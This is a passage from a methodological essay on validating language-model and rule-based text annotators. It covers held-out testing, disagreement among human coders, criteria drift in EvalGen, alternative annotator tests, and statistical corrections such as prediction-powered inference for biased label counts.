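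| Dataset | Labelled texts | Before | GPT-4 Turbo | RuleCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 40 | 71% | 81% | 92% |
| Amazon reviews | 20 | 60% | 70% | 77% |

The language model mostly added related words, such as "negotiations" to a rule about "talks". Its repairs corrected 90% of the labelled texts that had been wrong, but only 65% of the previously correct texts in the fake news dataset and 50% in the Amazon dataset stayed correct. RuleCleaner kept all of them correct. The comparison covers only two datasets and an old model, so a current one might do better.

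These gains contrast with ExecJudges, where revising programs on 16 labelled passages barely changed the results on other texts. The difference is probably due partly to these functions having much more room to improve, and partly to the label model that combined them. With the label model MeTaL, repair raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.3%, but with simple majority voting it raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.0%. In that test, switching from MeTaL to majority voting without repairing the functions would have improved accuracy nearly as much.

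Revision also requires more labelling than the number of labels suggests. Half of the labelled texts were ones that the original functions got wrong, and finding those requires labelling a larger pool. At 71% accuracy, someone would have to label about 70 random texts to find 20 errors.

Li and colleagues argue that the trees grow slowly enough to avoid overfitting. On text-message spam, the average repaired function had 14 nodes with 20 labelled texts and 25 nodes with 40. That is still more than one node for every two labelled texts, so accuracy on the full collections is much better evidence about overfitting than tree size is.

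### Refining the labels instead of the tool

*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) describes a method for correcting a prompt's labels without changing the prompt. A language model first sorts all the texts into a positive and a negative pile. People label 50 texts, which the method uses to estimate how many texts in each pile are actually positive. It then trains a classifier that allows for mistakes in both piles, relabels all the texts, and repeats the process.

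A small example explains how a classifier can learn from piles that contain errors. Suppose 80% of the first pile and 30% of the second are truly about long use. The word "winters" occurs in 17% of the first pile and 7% of the second. If $A$ is the share of true positives that contain the word and $B$ the share of true negatives, then

$$0.8A + 0.2B = 0.17 \qquad 0.3A + 0.7B = 0.07$$

The solution is $A$ = 21% and $B$ = 1%, so the word is much better evidence of long use than it appears from either pile. The actual method applies the same correction to the classifier's training errors.

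The correction works if the positive texts that the model labels negative resemble the ones it labels positive. That is a strong assumption about a language model's errors. If the model labels every review that mentions winters negative, the correction will attribute the word to the wrong class. More texts won't fix this, and 50 labels are too few to detect it.

Asano and colleagues compared their method with self-refinement, in which a model comments on its own labels and revises them. On test data that the classifier hadn't seen, self-refinement by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini helped slightly with classifying the sentiment of posts about COVID-19, but it made the labels worse for patents on green plastics and for a task about proteins. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, started well but didn't improve on any of the three tasks.

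The trained classifier improved over five rounds and finished ahead on all three tasks. This is good evidence that information from the texts can correct some errors that a model doesn't find by rereading its answers. The 50 labels alone may not explain the improvement, because the classifier also learned from the rest of the collection. On a fake-news task where the first labels were only about 60% accurate, the method improved accuracy only a little.

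### A protocol and the number of labels it needs

Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled texts into three parts. The team uses 10–20% to explore, 40–60% to select among the finished candidates, and 20–30% to evaluate the winner. With 500 labels, a reasonable plan would be:

1. Draw 500 texts at random from the whole collection and set aside 150 for the final test. Nobody looks at them, and no model sees them, until step 5.
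2. Use 75 texts to explore. People and models can read the errors, revise the code or the prompt, and try as many ideas as they like.
3. Choose about five candidates, including the first version, and stop revising them.
4. Score all the candidates on the remaining 275 texts and keep the best. If two are nearly tied, take the simpler or cheaper one.
5. Run the winner once on the 150 held-out texts. Report its accuracy, precision and recall with their intervals, along with the score of a tool that always gives the most common label.

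If the winner fails and the team revises it, the 150 texts become development data. The new version then needs a new held-out sample.

With 275 texts, the standard error of the difference between two similar candidates is about two points, so a real gap of four or five points will usually show. If accuracy is about 90%, the final test will measure it to within five points. At a minute per text, 500 labels take one person a little more than eight hours. AutoQual would need a test like this for each of its ten features, although a reader could answer all ten questions about the same review.

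Measuring recall for a rare category takes more texts. If one review in ten is about long use, the 150 test texts will contain about 15 such reviews. A tool that finds 12 of them has a measured recall of 80%, with an interval from 52% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way takes about 62 positive reviews, or 620 random texts. For a category found in 3% of texts, it takes about 2,000 random texts.

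For a tool with 80% precision and 80% recall, stratifying by the tool's own labels would reduce the 620 texts only to about 500, because the missed reviews are scattered among thousands that the tool correctly labelled 0. With that larger test, checking whether the gains from revision hold on new texts takes about 850 labels in all.

A team that can't get 500 labels should drop the search for the best version rather than the final test. It can write one annotator, check it on 59 random texts and leave it unchanged afterwards. If the check finds no errors, the annotator's error rate is probably below 5%.

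## What counts as the right label

Testing a tool on a held-out sample measures how often it agrees with the person who labelled the sample. This agreement rate is the tool's accuracy only if the person's labels are right, and many questions about texts have no answer key to check those labels against.

Researchers usually treat human labels as the standard, for good reasons. Whether a review reports long use depends on how readers understand the review, so it can't be tested the way a program can be tested by running it. In such tasks human judgment defines the correct label, as Omar, Dror and colleagues argue in *AltRA-Test* (2026). The person who wrote the codebook's durability question can also decide whether two washes count as long use, while a model can only guess that decision. Human labels are also an external check on the writer model.

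People often disagree about the right label, and on some tasks they agree about as often as chance would predict. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, three coders labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where two coders gave the same yes-or-no label to only 53% of texts. It was below 0.4 in half of the studies. The coders had no training and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably do better.

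The choice of labellers also matters. For two of the studies, the team recruited five subject experts and compared them with crowd workers on the 20 texts on which the models disagreed least. Pairs of experts agreed on 93% of these texts and experts agreed with models on 90%, but crowd workers agreed with experts on only 68%. Fatigue may make labels worse still, so Nakamura and colleagues gave each crowd worker only 20 texts, though they didn't measure its effect.

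Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 language students decide whether sentences from TED talks expressed a feeling, judged someone's conduct or appraised a thing. Even after a semester of practice, the students agreed poorly. Language models did better when the team scored them against a senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences, and a fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.77. The same models would have scored lower against the students' labels. But only one senior researcher labelled the sentences, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed.

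### EvalGen and criteria drift

A person's labels can also change over time as their criteria change with the examples they see. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool for developers who need to check a language model's output, such as thousands of product descriptions. Each check is a small annotator that labels an output pass or fail.

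EvalGen works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit or the absence of links. The developer can edit, delete or add criteria, and choose code or a prompt for each.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs. It discards any that crash.
3. Meanwhile, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that seem likely to be bad and outputs that seem likely to be good.
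4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades.

Two numbers describe how well a set of checks matches the grades. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. Alignment combines them:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{false failure rate})}{\text{coverage} + (1 - \text{false failure rate})}$$

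Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses both criteria and checks without consulting anyone. The two tasks were summarising 84 medical conversations without personal details and writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all these grades, and EvalGen received 16 per task.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
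|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On the product task, EvalGen's checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and SPADE's caught 24. Each set also wrongly rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. On the medical task, EvalGen needed fewer checks than SPADE, but both systems missed about 18 of the 27 bad summaries.

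Shankar and colleagues credit the human choice of criteria for EvalGen's gain on products. That is plausible, but other factors may have contributed. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, so the criteria probably fitted the grades better than someone else's would have. SPADE also looks for the smallest acceptable set of checks, not the set with the best coverage. To catch negative remarks, SPADE used a Python function that searched for phrases like "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used a prompt, which may account for part of the gain.

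The team then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Most worked on a program that finds well-known people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether the finished checks matched their grades, they gave scores between 1 and 6, with four above the midpoint and four below.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two people had a rule that the extracted names must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One of them twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see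 it."

More grades could not always fix a mismatch. All the participants wanted a rule against hashtags, and two of them received the same code, which checked for the "#" character. One was happy for the program to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" as long as it dropped the symbol, so the check matched that person's grades. The other didn't want "Nike" extracted at all, but every candidate check interpreted the rule in the same way, so there was no better one to select.

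Someone labelling 200 reviews for durability could easily have the same experience. Suppose they decide halfway through that damage after two washes does count as long use. Under the new rule, 24 reviews should be labelled 1, but four of these are in the first half and still have a 0. A tool that follows the new rule perfectly will score 98% for accuracy but only 83% for precision, because the reference contains four outdated labels. The person has to go back and relabel the first hundred.

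A study of nine people working briefly on a task that wasn't their own can show that drift happens, but not how common it is or when it stops. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they come across new mistakes. A codebook for a fixed collection of reviews seems more likely to stop changing than criteria for a program whose output changes with every new model.

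Later work raises the question of whether drift is an improvement. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts, lay users and a language model also changed their criteria after seeing outputs. They added more criteria about formatting and readability, while some of the people's earlier themes became less common. The paper discusses whether this is genuine drift or a reaction to those particular outputs, which would be a kind of overfitting. One test would be to give people different outputs and see whether they still want the new criteria.

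### The case that people and models are equivalent

When a model and a person disagree, most researchers count it as the model's error. Nakamura and colleagues argue that this is often unjustified, because two careful people would have disagreed about the same text. They use the term "observational equivalence" for cases where a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other and has trouble with the same texts. In these cases, the quality of the labels gives little reason to prefer the person's.

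Their data support the argument well. The table covers 13 models, but the second row leaves out Mistral-7B, the oldest and weakest.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and the people | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Model matches one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
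| Model matches one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

The 89% and 81% should be compared with how often a person matches two others who agree. If three people give yes-or-no labels and pairs of them agree on a share $p$ of texts, that figure is $(3p-1)/(2p)$. Based on the published agreement rates, it is about 92% for the first group of studies and 81% for the second. So on texts that two people agreed on, the models matched the third person nearly as often as those two people did.

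Clearer rules helped both the human coders and the models. Rewriting the codebook raised the alpha among the coders to 0.64, and several recent models using the new version reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the instructions were longer.

The result held up with a detailed codebook written by other researchers. On the BFRS reports of political violence, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three coders averaged 0.46. BFRS has been public for years, so some of its labels may have been in the models' training data.

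### Telling ambiguity from shared error

Equal agreement rates can hide many errors. Suppose two people label 100 reviews for durability and agree on 80. A model matches them on 70 of those 80 and differs from both on the other ten. On the 20 reviews where the people disagree, the model must match one of them each time, so it matches each person on ten on average. Its agreement with each person therefore averages 80 reviews, the same as their agreement with each other. Yet the model is probably wrong on ten reviews that neither person found difficult, such as the one for the coat that is "still going strong two winters on".

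If two people agree on a share $h$ of texts, a model can agree with each of them as often as they agree with each other, while contradicting both on a share $(1-h)/2$ of all texts. The more the two people disagree, the more of these errors the model can make.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) is a possible real example. The study used a Llama model to label how chatbots respond when a user disputes an answer. One question was whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. On this question, the model agreed with a human annotator about as well as two human annotators agreed with each other (kappa 0.52 and 0.54). But when the two humans agreed, the model gave their label only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, raised this to 85.2%. On the study's other three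 questions, the model matched the humans' shared label between 84% and 96% of the time.

The 44.9% is strangely low. The model matched the first annotator on 70.9% of all 320 responses, and the second annotator labelled 100 of these. If both figures are right, the model matched the first annotator on at most 62% of those 100 responses and at least 75% of the rest. The 100 responses may have been unusually difficult, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, testing the model on texts where people agree is still useful, because average agreement doesn't measure the same thing.

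Disagreement among people doesn't prove that a text is ambiguous either. A long review might mention a second winter once, in the middle of a paragraph about sizing. Some readers will miss it, so they will disagree, even though the codebook allows only one label. "It held up on our trip" is ambiguous, because nobody can tell whether the trip lasted a weekend or half a year. Both reviews would divide people and models, so the pattern Nakamura and colleagues found fits hard texts as well as ambiguous ones.

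Several checks can help to tell ambiguity from error:

- Ask each side to defend its label from the codebook. If both can, the text or the rule is ambiguous. If only one can, the other made a mistake.
- Clarify the rule and have everyone label the text again. Disagreement caused by a vague rule should shrink, while a model that ignores the rule will keep its old label.
- Read texts on which all the models agree, since ambiguity tends to divide models and a shared error doesn't.

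The expert labels collected by Nakamura and colleagues provide a little evidence of the last kind. On the 20 texts where the models disagreed least, they agreed with each other 98.6% of the time. Experts agreed with the models 89.5% of the time and with each other 93.3% of the time, a gap that could come from one or two texts. The labels show no sign of widespread shared error, but 20 texts are too few to rule out rare shared errors, such as all four of Gun's models missing the same clauses.

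### When experts can't settle it

One way to resolve a dispute between a model's label and a person's is to ask experts to choose between them. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) tried this in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, using messages that people had written to therapists. The labels were for cognitive distortions, which are biased patterns of thought, such as assuming that someone who didn't say hello must dislike you. The original annotators had agreed on only 33.7% of the messages that two of them labelled.

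The team had GPT-4 label each message five times and kept the labels that appeared at least four times. The five runs agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78. Three psychology experts, one of them an author of the paper, then reviewed 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the original annotators differed, without knowing which label was whose. Each expert sided with GPT-4 about as often as with the original annotators. Kappa among the experts was only 0.20, and one of them rejected both labels in 45% of cases.

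An even split could mean that each source was right about half the time, or that the experts were close to guessing. Their low agreement makes guessing hard to rule out. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the messages, which often describe events without stating what the writer thought about them. A therapist would ask another question before naming a distortion. Some of these messages may have no right label, because the text doesn't contain the information the codebook requires.

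A model's consistency doesn't show that its label is right. In one message, a mother describes her five-year-old daughter hearing voices. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 labelled the message "personalization", or taking undue responsibility, in all five runs, while GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers on each set of labels. At naming the main distortion, the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels reached an F1 of 0.559, compared with 0.384 for the one trained on the original labels. But they tested each classifier on labels from the same source as its training labels. The result shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict, which would also be true of labels from a labeller that made the same mistakes every time. Sharma and colleagues call the expert review inconclusive.

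### The alternative annotator test

It may be enough for a team to know that the tool labels texts as well as another person would, without knowing the right label for every text. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this, which needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person and the tool with the people who remain. On each text, whichever of the two matches more of the others is closer, and ties count for both. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of texts on which the tool does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the tool. The tool beats that person if the data show convincingly that

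$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the tool. A tool that beats at least half of the people passes.

Suppose three people and a tool label 100 reviews for durability, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The numbers are invented.

| Person left out | Tool closer | Person closer | Tied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 84 | 0.002 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 86 | 0.005 |
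| Carla | 1 | 7 | 92 | 0.08 |

For Ana, $\rho^f$ is 93% and $\rho^h$ is 91%. After correcting for three comparisons, the tool beats Ana and Ben but not Carla. Beating two of the three is enough to pass.

However, a tool that labels every review 0 would produce these same results. All three people gave a 1 to the same seven reviews, and the tool missed all of them. Ana also gave a 1 to nine reviews that nobody else did, Ben to seven and Carla to one. On those reviews, the tool's 0 matches the majority and counts in its favor, even though its labels don't depend on the text. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, which a team studying a rare category should use.

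The newer test by Omar and colleagues, whose team includes all three people who wrote the original, avoids this problem. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts, replaces one human label per text with the tool's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, a tool passes if disagreement, defined as one minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%. In the example, alpha among the three people is 0.49, so disagreement may rise from 0.51 to about 0.56. The tool that always returns 0 raises it to about 0.79 and fails badly. The newer test also works when different people labelled different texts, as in 11 of the 20 datasets the team studied.

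Calderon and colleagues found that at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, given a suitable prompt. Omar and colleagues found that 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 47%, though some will pass by luck when the best of several prompts is picked. Success depended mainly on the task, so both tests need repeating for each new question, even with the same model.

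In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied political events, instead require that replacing a person with a model leave agreement about the same. Their model met this standard for film ratings but not for judging political claims. Omar and colleagues object that such a test would also reject a model that raised agreement, an increase most teams would welcome.

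Passing any of these tests means the tool is an acceptable substitute for a typical member of the group. If the group misunderstands the codebook, a tool that misapplies it in the same way will pass easily. The tests also depend on people agreeing with each other to some extent. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which would rule out using it for emotive rhetoric.

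### Labelling blind or approving labels

People can label texts without seeing the tool's answers, or they can check those answers and correct the wrong ones. Checking is faster, but seeing a label may influence the person's judgment, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A checker who sees a 0 next to a review of a coat now worn by a second child may not consider how old the coat must be.

The only direct comparison here is very small. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, asked two people to check a model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities in 40 Polish texts. The two people agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the team hid the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The team then showed the labels again while the two people checked 160 more texts.

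With only two annotators and a "slight" drop of unstated size, the paper can't show that anchoring is harmless. It also doesn't make clear whether the blind round used new texts. If it used the same 40, the annotators may have remembered some of the model's answers. On a measure that counts only the qualities annotators marked as present, the model scored 0.82 and 0.80 with the two annotators, who scored 0.79 with each other. Anchoring would produce that pattern, because both annotators started from the model's labels, but so would a model that is good at the task.

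If blind labelling takes a minute per text, the 150 texts in a final test take two and a half hours. Approving the tool's labels instead would save only about 50 minutes, so it makes sense to label those texts blind and keep the faster method for exploration, where a few overlooked errors do less harm. A team that wants to measure its own anchoring could show annotators the tool's labels for a random half of the texts and compare how often they agree with the tool in each half.

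EvalGen sensibly has its users grade outputs before they see the checks' results. Afterwards, they could look at the results for all 100 outputs, but eight of the nine practitioners judged the checks by looking at the outputs that had failed. Only one looked for bad outputs that had passed every check. People reviewing a tool's labels probably also tend to look at what it flagged, which would leave the cases it missed unread.

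### Outcomes as a reference

Votes, clicks and sales don't depend on how anyone interprets a codebook. But a search guided by them, like AutoQual's, can favour a tool meant to measure durability that actually measures length, and the effect can be large.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 clothing reviews are long, and that 60% of the long reviews and 20% of the short ones receive helpful votes. Of the 100 reviews that discuss durability after long use, 60 are long. Readers reward length and don't care about durability. Two tools are meant to identify the reviews that discuss durability. One labels every review correctly, while the other marks every long review as discussing durability.

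| | Reviews labelled 1 with helpful votes | Reviews labelled 0 with helpful votes | Precision for durability | Recall for durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect durability tool | 44% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool that detects length | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The tool that detects length predicts votes much better, so the search would choose it. That may be fine if the shop only wants to rank reviews, but if it reports that customers value information about durability, it will be wrong. Comparing reviews of similar length would expose the problem, though someone would have to suspect length first. Within such a group, the perfect tool's labels would no longer predict votes, and the length tool would give every review the same label.

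A correct tool can also fail to predict an outcome, because what it measures may not affect that outcome. Whether a tool's labels predict votes is therefore poor evidence of whether the labels mean what they are supposed to mean.

Some outside facts are much closer to what the label means. A shop usually knows when a customer bought an item and when the review appeared. Someone who received boots yesterday can't report months of wear, so a durability tool that gives many 1s to reviews posted within a week of delivery is almost certainly counting guesses. The dates won't show whether the tool missed a review describing two winters of wear, or whether a review posted a year later discusses durability at all. But they would expose the tool that detects length, since people can write long reviews on the first day.

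## How labelling errors change the conclusions drawn from the labels

Most teams that label a collection of texts want to estimate a number, such as the share of reviews that discuss durability or the difference in that share between two products. A tool can score well against held-out human labels and still produce a badly wrong estimate.

### Counting a rare category

Suppose 5% of a shop's 10,000 reviews discuss durability after long use. A tool finds 80% of them and correctly labels 95% of the other reviews.

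| | About long use | Not about long use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: 1 | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Tool: 0 | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool labels 94% of the reviews correctly, but it labels 8.75% of them 1 when the true share is 5%. Most of the reviews are about other things, so wrongly labelling just 5% of those as 1 produces more incorrect 1s than correct ones.

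The size of the overcount follows from precision and recall:

$$\frac{\text{reported share}}{\text{true share}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

A tool with 80% recall and 46% precision (400 of the 875 items it labels 1 are correct) reports 1.75 times the true share of 1s. A tool with 50% recall and 50% precision would report exactly the right share, even though half of its 1s would be wrong.

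Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from recent social science articles. They used texts that weren't freely available online, so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the human labels in training. Its median accuracy was 85%, but on nine of the tasks either precision or recall was below 50%. Recall was higher than precision on 20 tasks, so GPT-4 overcounted the category in those tasks.

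GPT-4's performance on one question was also a poor predictor of its performance on the next. Its F1 scores on two questions from the same dataset were 0.26 and 0.81. Pangakis and colleagues therefore argued that researchers must check a model against human labels on every new task, and *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), a later version of the study, repeats the advice. Current models would probably score higher than GPT-4. But even when a model scores well, counts based on its labels are biased unless researchers use the measured errors to correct them.

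### Correcting the share

Let $\theta$ be the true share, $r$ the tool's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, which is the share of negative texts that it labels 1. The tool's 1s come from the positives it finds and the negatives it gets wrong, so it reports

$$p = r\theta + f(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true share. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

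The formula works only if $r$ and $f$ are accurate, and for a rare category the corrected share depends heavily on the estimate of $f$. Suppose a person reads 100 reviews that aren't about long use. A tool with a true false positive rate of 5% could easily mislabel as few as two of them or as many as nine. With two errors, the corrected share would be 8.7%, hardly better than the uncorrected figure, and with nine it would be −0.4%.

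The formula also fails when the tool is weak, because it divides by $r - f$. If that difference is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported share shifts the result by ten points.

Finally, the error rates must be measured on the same kind of texts that the tool is counting. A team can easily violate this requirement when it compares two groups.

### A difference that does not exist

If a tool has the same error rates in two groups, it makes the gap between them look smaller. The tool above would turn a true gap of 10 points into one of 7.5. If its error rates differ between the groups, it can show a gap where none exists.

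Suppose a shop compares reviews of coats and boots. In both groups, 10% of the reviews discuss durability after long use, and the tool finds 80% of those. But its false positive rate is 2% for coats and 8% for boots, perhaps because people who buy boots often predict that they will last.

| | Coats | Boots |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| About long use | 500 | 500 |
| Correctly labelled 1 | 400 | 400 |
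| Wrongly labelled 1 | 90 | 360 |
| Share reported | 9.8% | 15.2% |

The tool is 93.5% accurate overall, but its labels show a 5.4-point gap where none exists. The 95% interval runs from 4.1 to 6.7 points, so the gap would be statistically significant under any standard test.

A final test on 150 random reviews probably wouldn't reveal the problem. It would include about 68 negative reviews of each product, with roughly one false positive among the coats and five among the boots, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

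Correcting both shares with the tool's overall false positive rate of 5% gives 6.4% for coats and 13.6% for boots, which widens the false gap to 7.2 points. Using each group's own false positive rate gives the correct share of 10% for both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real data. Mistral Large graded two smaller models' answers to biology exam questions. The difference $r - f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In these tests, using one set of error rates for both models could lead a researcher to conclude confidently that the better model was worse.

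In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), Yang and Wang simulate a study of whether a new drug causes more side effects than an older one. Three imaginary annotators read 10,000 patient records. A regression then estimates the drug's effect, whose true value is 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
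| Misses more side effects among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the best estimate. Of the two more accurate ones, one overestimates and the other underestimates, so a team that chose its annotator by accuracy would have got a worse estimate.

### How often research conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labelling errors change a result. They had 18 models label texts for 37 annotation tasks from published social science datasets, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

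Each test was run with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if only one of the two tests showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

| Source of labels | Finds a difference that human labels don't | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
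| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. It gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels, so it isn't the share of conclusions that were wrong. By this measure, the smallest models did hardly better than random labels. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences three times as often as random labels did, presumably because a model's errors often form a pattern and random errors rarely do.

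More accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement among the human annotators didn't predict a low risk, and a model that passed the alternative annotator test could still lead to wrong conclusions.

A dishonest researcher could often get a false result by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of the hypotheses where researchers using the human labels would find no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. For 68% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it.

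Honest researchers also have to choose a model. Always using GPT-4o instead of the smallest Llama model cut the risk of a wrong conclusion from 50% to 31%, and choosing the best model for each task on a human-labelled sample cut it by about four more percentage points. Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, but this is weak evidence that prompts don't matter. Their regression explains only 15% of the variation, and it already controls for F1, which a better prompt would improve.

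Dallas Card, in the essay *Language Model Hacking*, finds the general result convincing but questions the error rates. About half of the hypotheses came from automatic splits, such as texts with and without a certain keyword, and the keyword may influence a model's label. Some of the "false" differences may also be real, because almost any two groups of texts differ a little, and a non-significant result with human labels doesn't prove that they are the same. Card would have preferred more random splits, where any difference must be due to chance.

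The 31% is therefore a rough figure for one mix of hypotheses and for models from 2024 and 2025. It also depends on the human labels being correct, which Nakamura and colleagues would dispute.

Yang and Wang's reanalysis of two published studies is less open to that objection, because their models' results also contradict one another. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils, human graders' scores for the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. When eight language models graded the essays instead, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight estimates indicated that the programme worked, but they can't all be right about the size of its effect. The model whose scores agreed best with the human graders' scores didn't give the effect estimate closest to theirs.

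The other study examined whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced the original finding, while labels from others suggested that state television blames officials for bad news.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests that researchers commit to an analysis in advance and run it on the next model to be released. This stops them from picking a model for its result, but the new model may still make different errors on coats than on boots.

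### Prediction-powered inference

A better repair is to have a person label a random sample and use it to measure how far off the tool's answer is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this for averages, regression coefficients and other quantities. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{tool's average}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)}_{\text{tool's average error}}$$

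where $f$ is the tool's label and $y$ the person's. The tool's average comes from $N$ texts that nobody has read, and the average error comes from $n$ texts that both have labelled.

Suppose the tool labels 10,000 unread reviews and marks 8.75% of them as being about long use. A person labels 500 other random reviews and finds 25 about long use. The tool marks 20 of those 25 correctly and 24 others wrongly, for a total of 44. This is an overcount of 19 in 500, or 3.8 percentage points, so the corrected share for the 10,000 reviews is 8.75% − 3.8% = 4.95%.

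The 95% interval depends on how much the errors and the tool's labels vary:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f - y)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

For these reviews, combining the person's 500 labels with 10,000 machine labels gives a margin of error of ±2.2 points. The person's labels alone would have given 5.0% ± 1.9 points, so adding the machine labels made the estimate less precise. The tool made 29 mistakes in the sample, more than the 25 positive reviews it contained, so the tool's error is harder to measure than the share of positive reviews.

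*PPI++* (2023) avoids most of this problem by giving the machine labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the person's average, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the tool's averages on the unread reviews and on the sample. A weight of 0 leaves the tool out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is higher when the tool's labels follow the person's more closely, and in this example it is about 0.42. The estimate is then 5.0% ± 1.6 points. Reaching that precision without the tool would take about 730 human labels.

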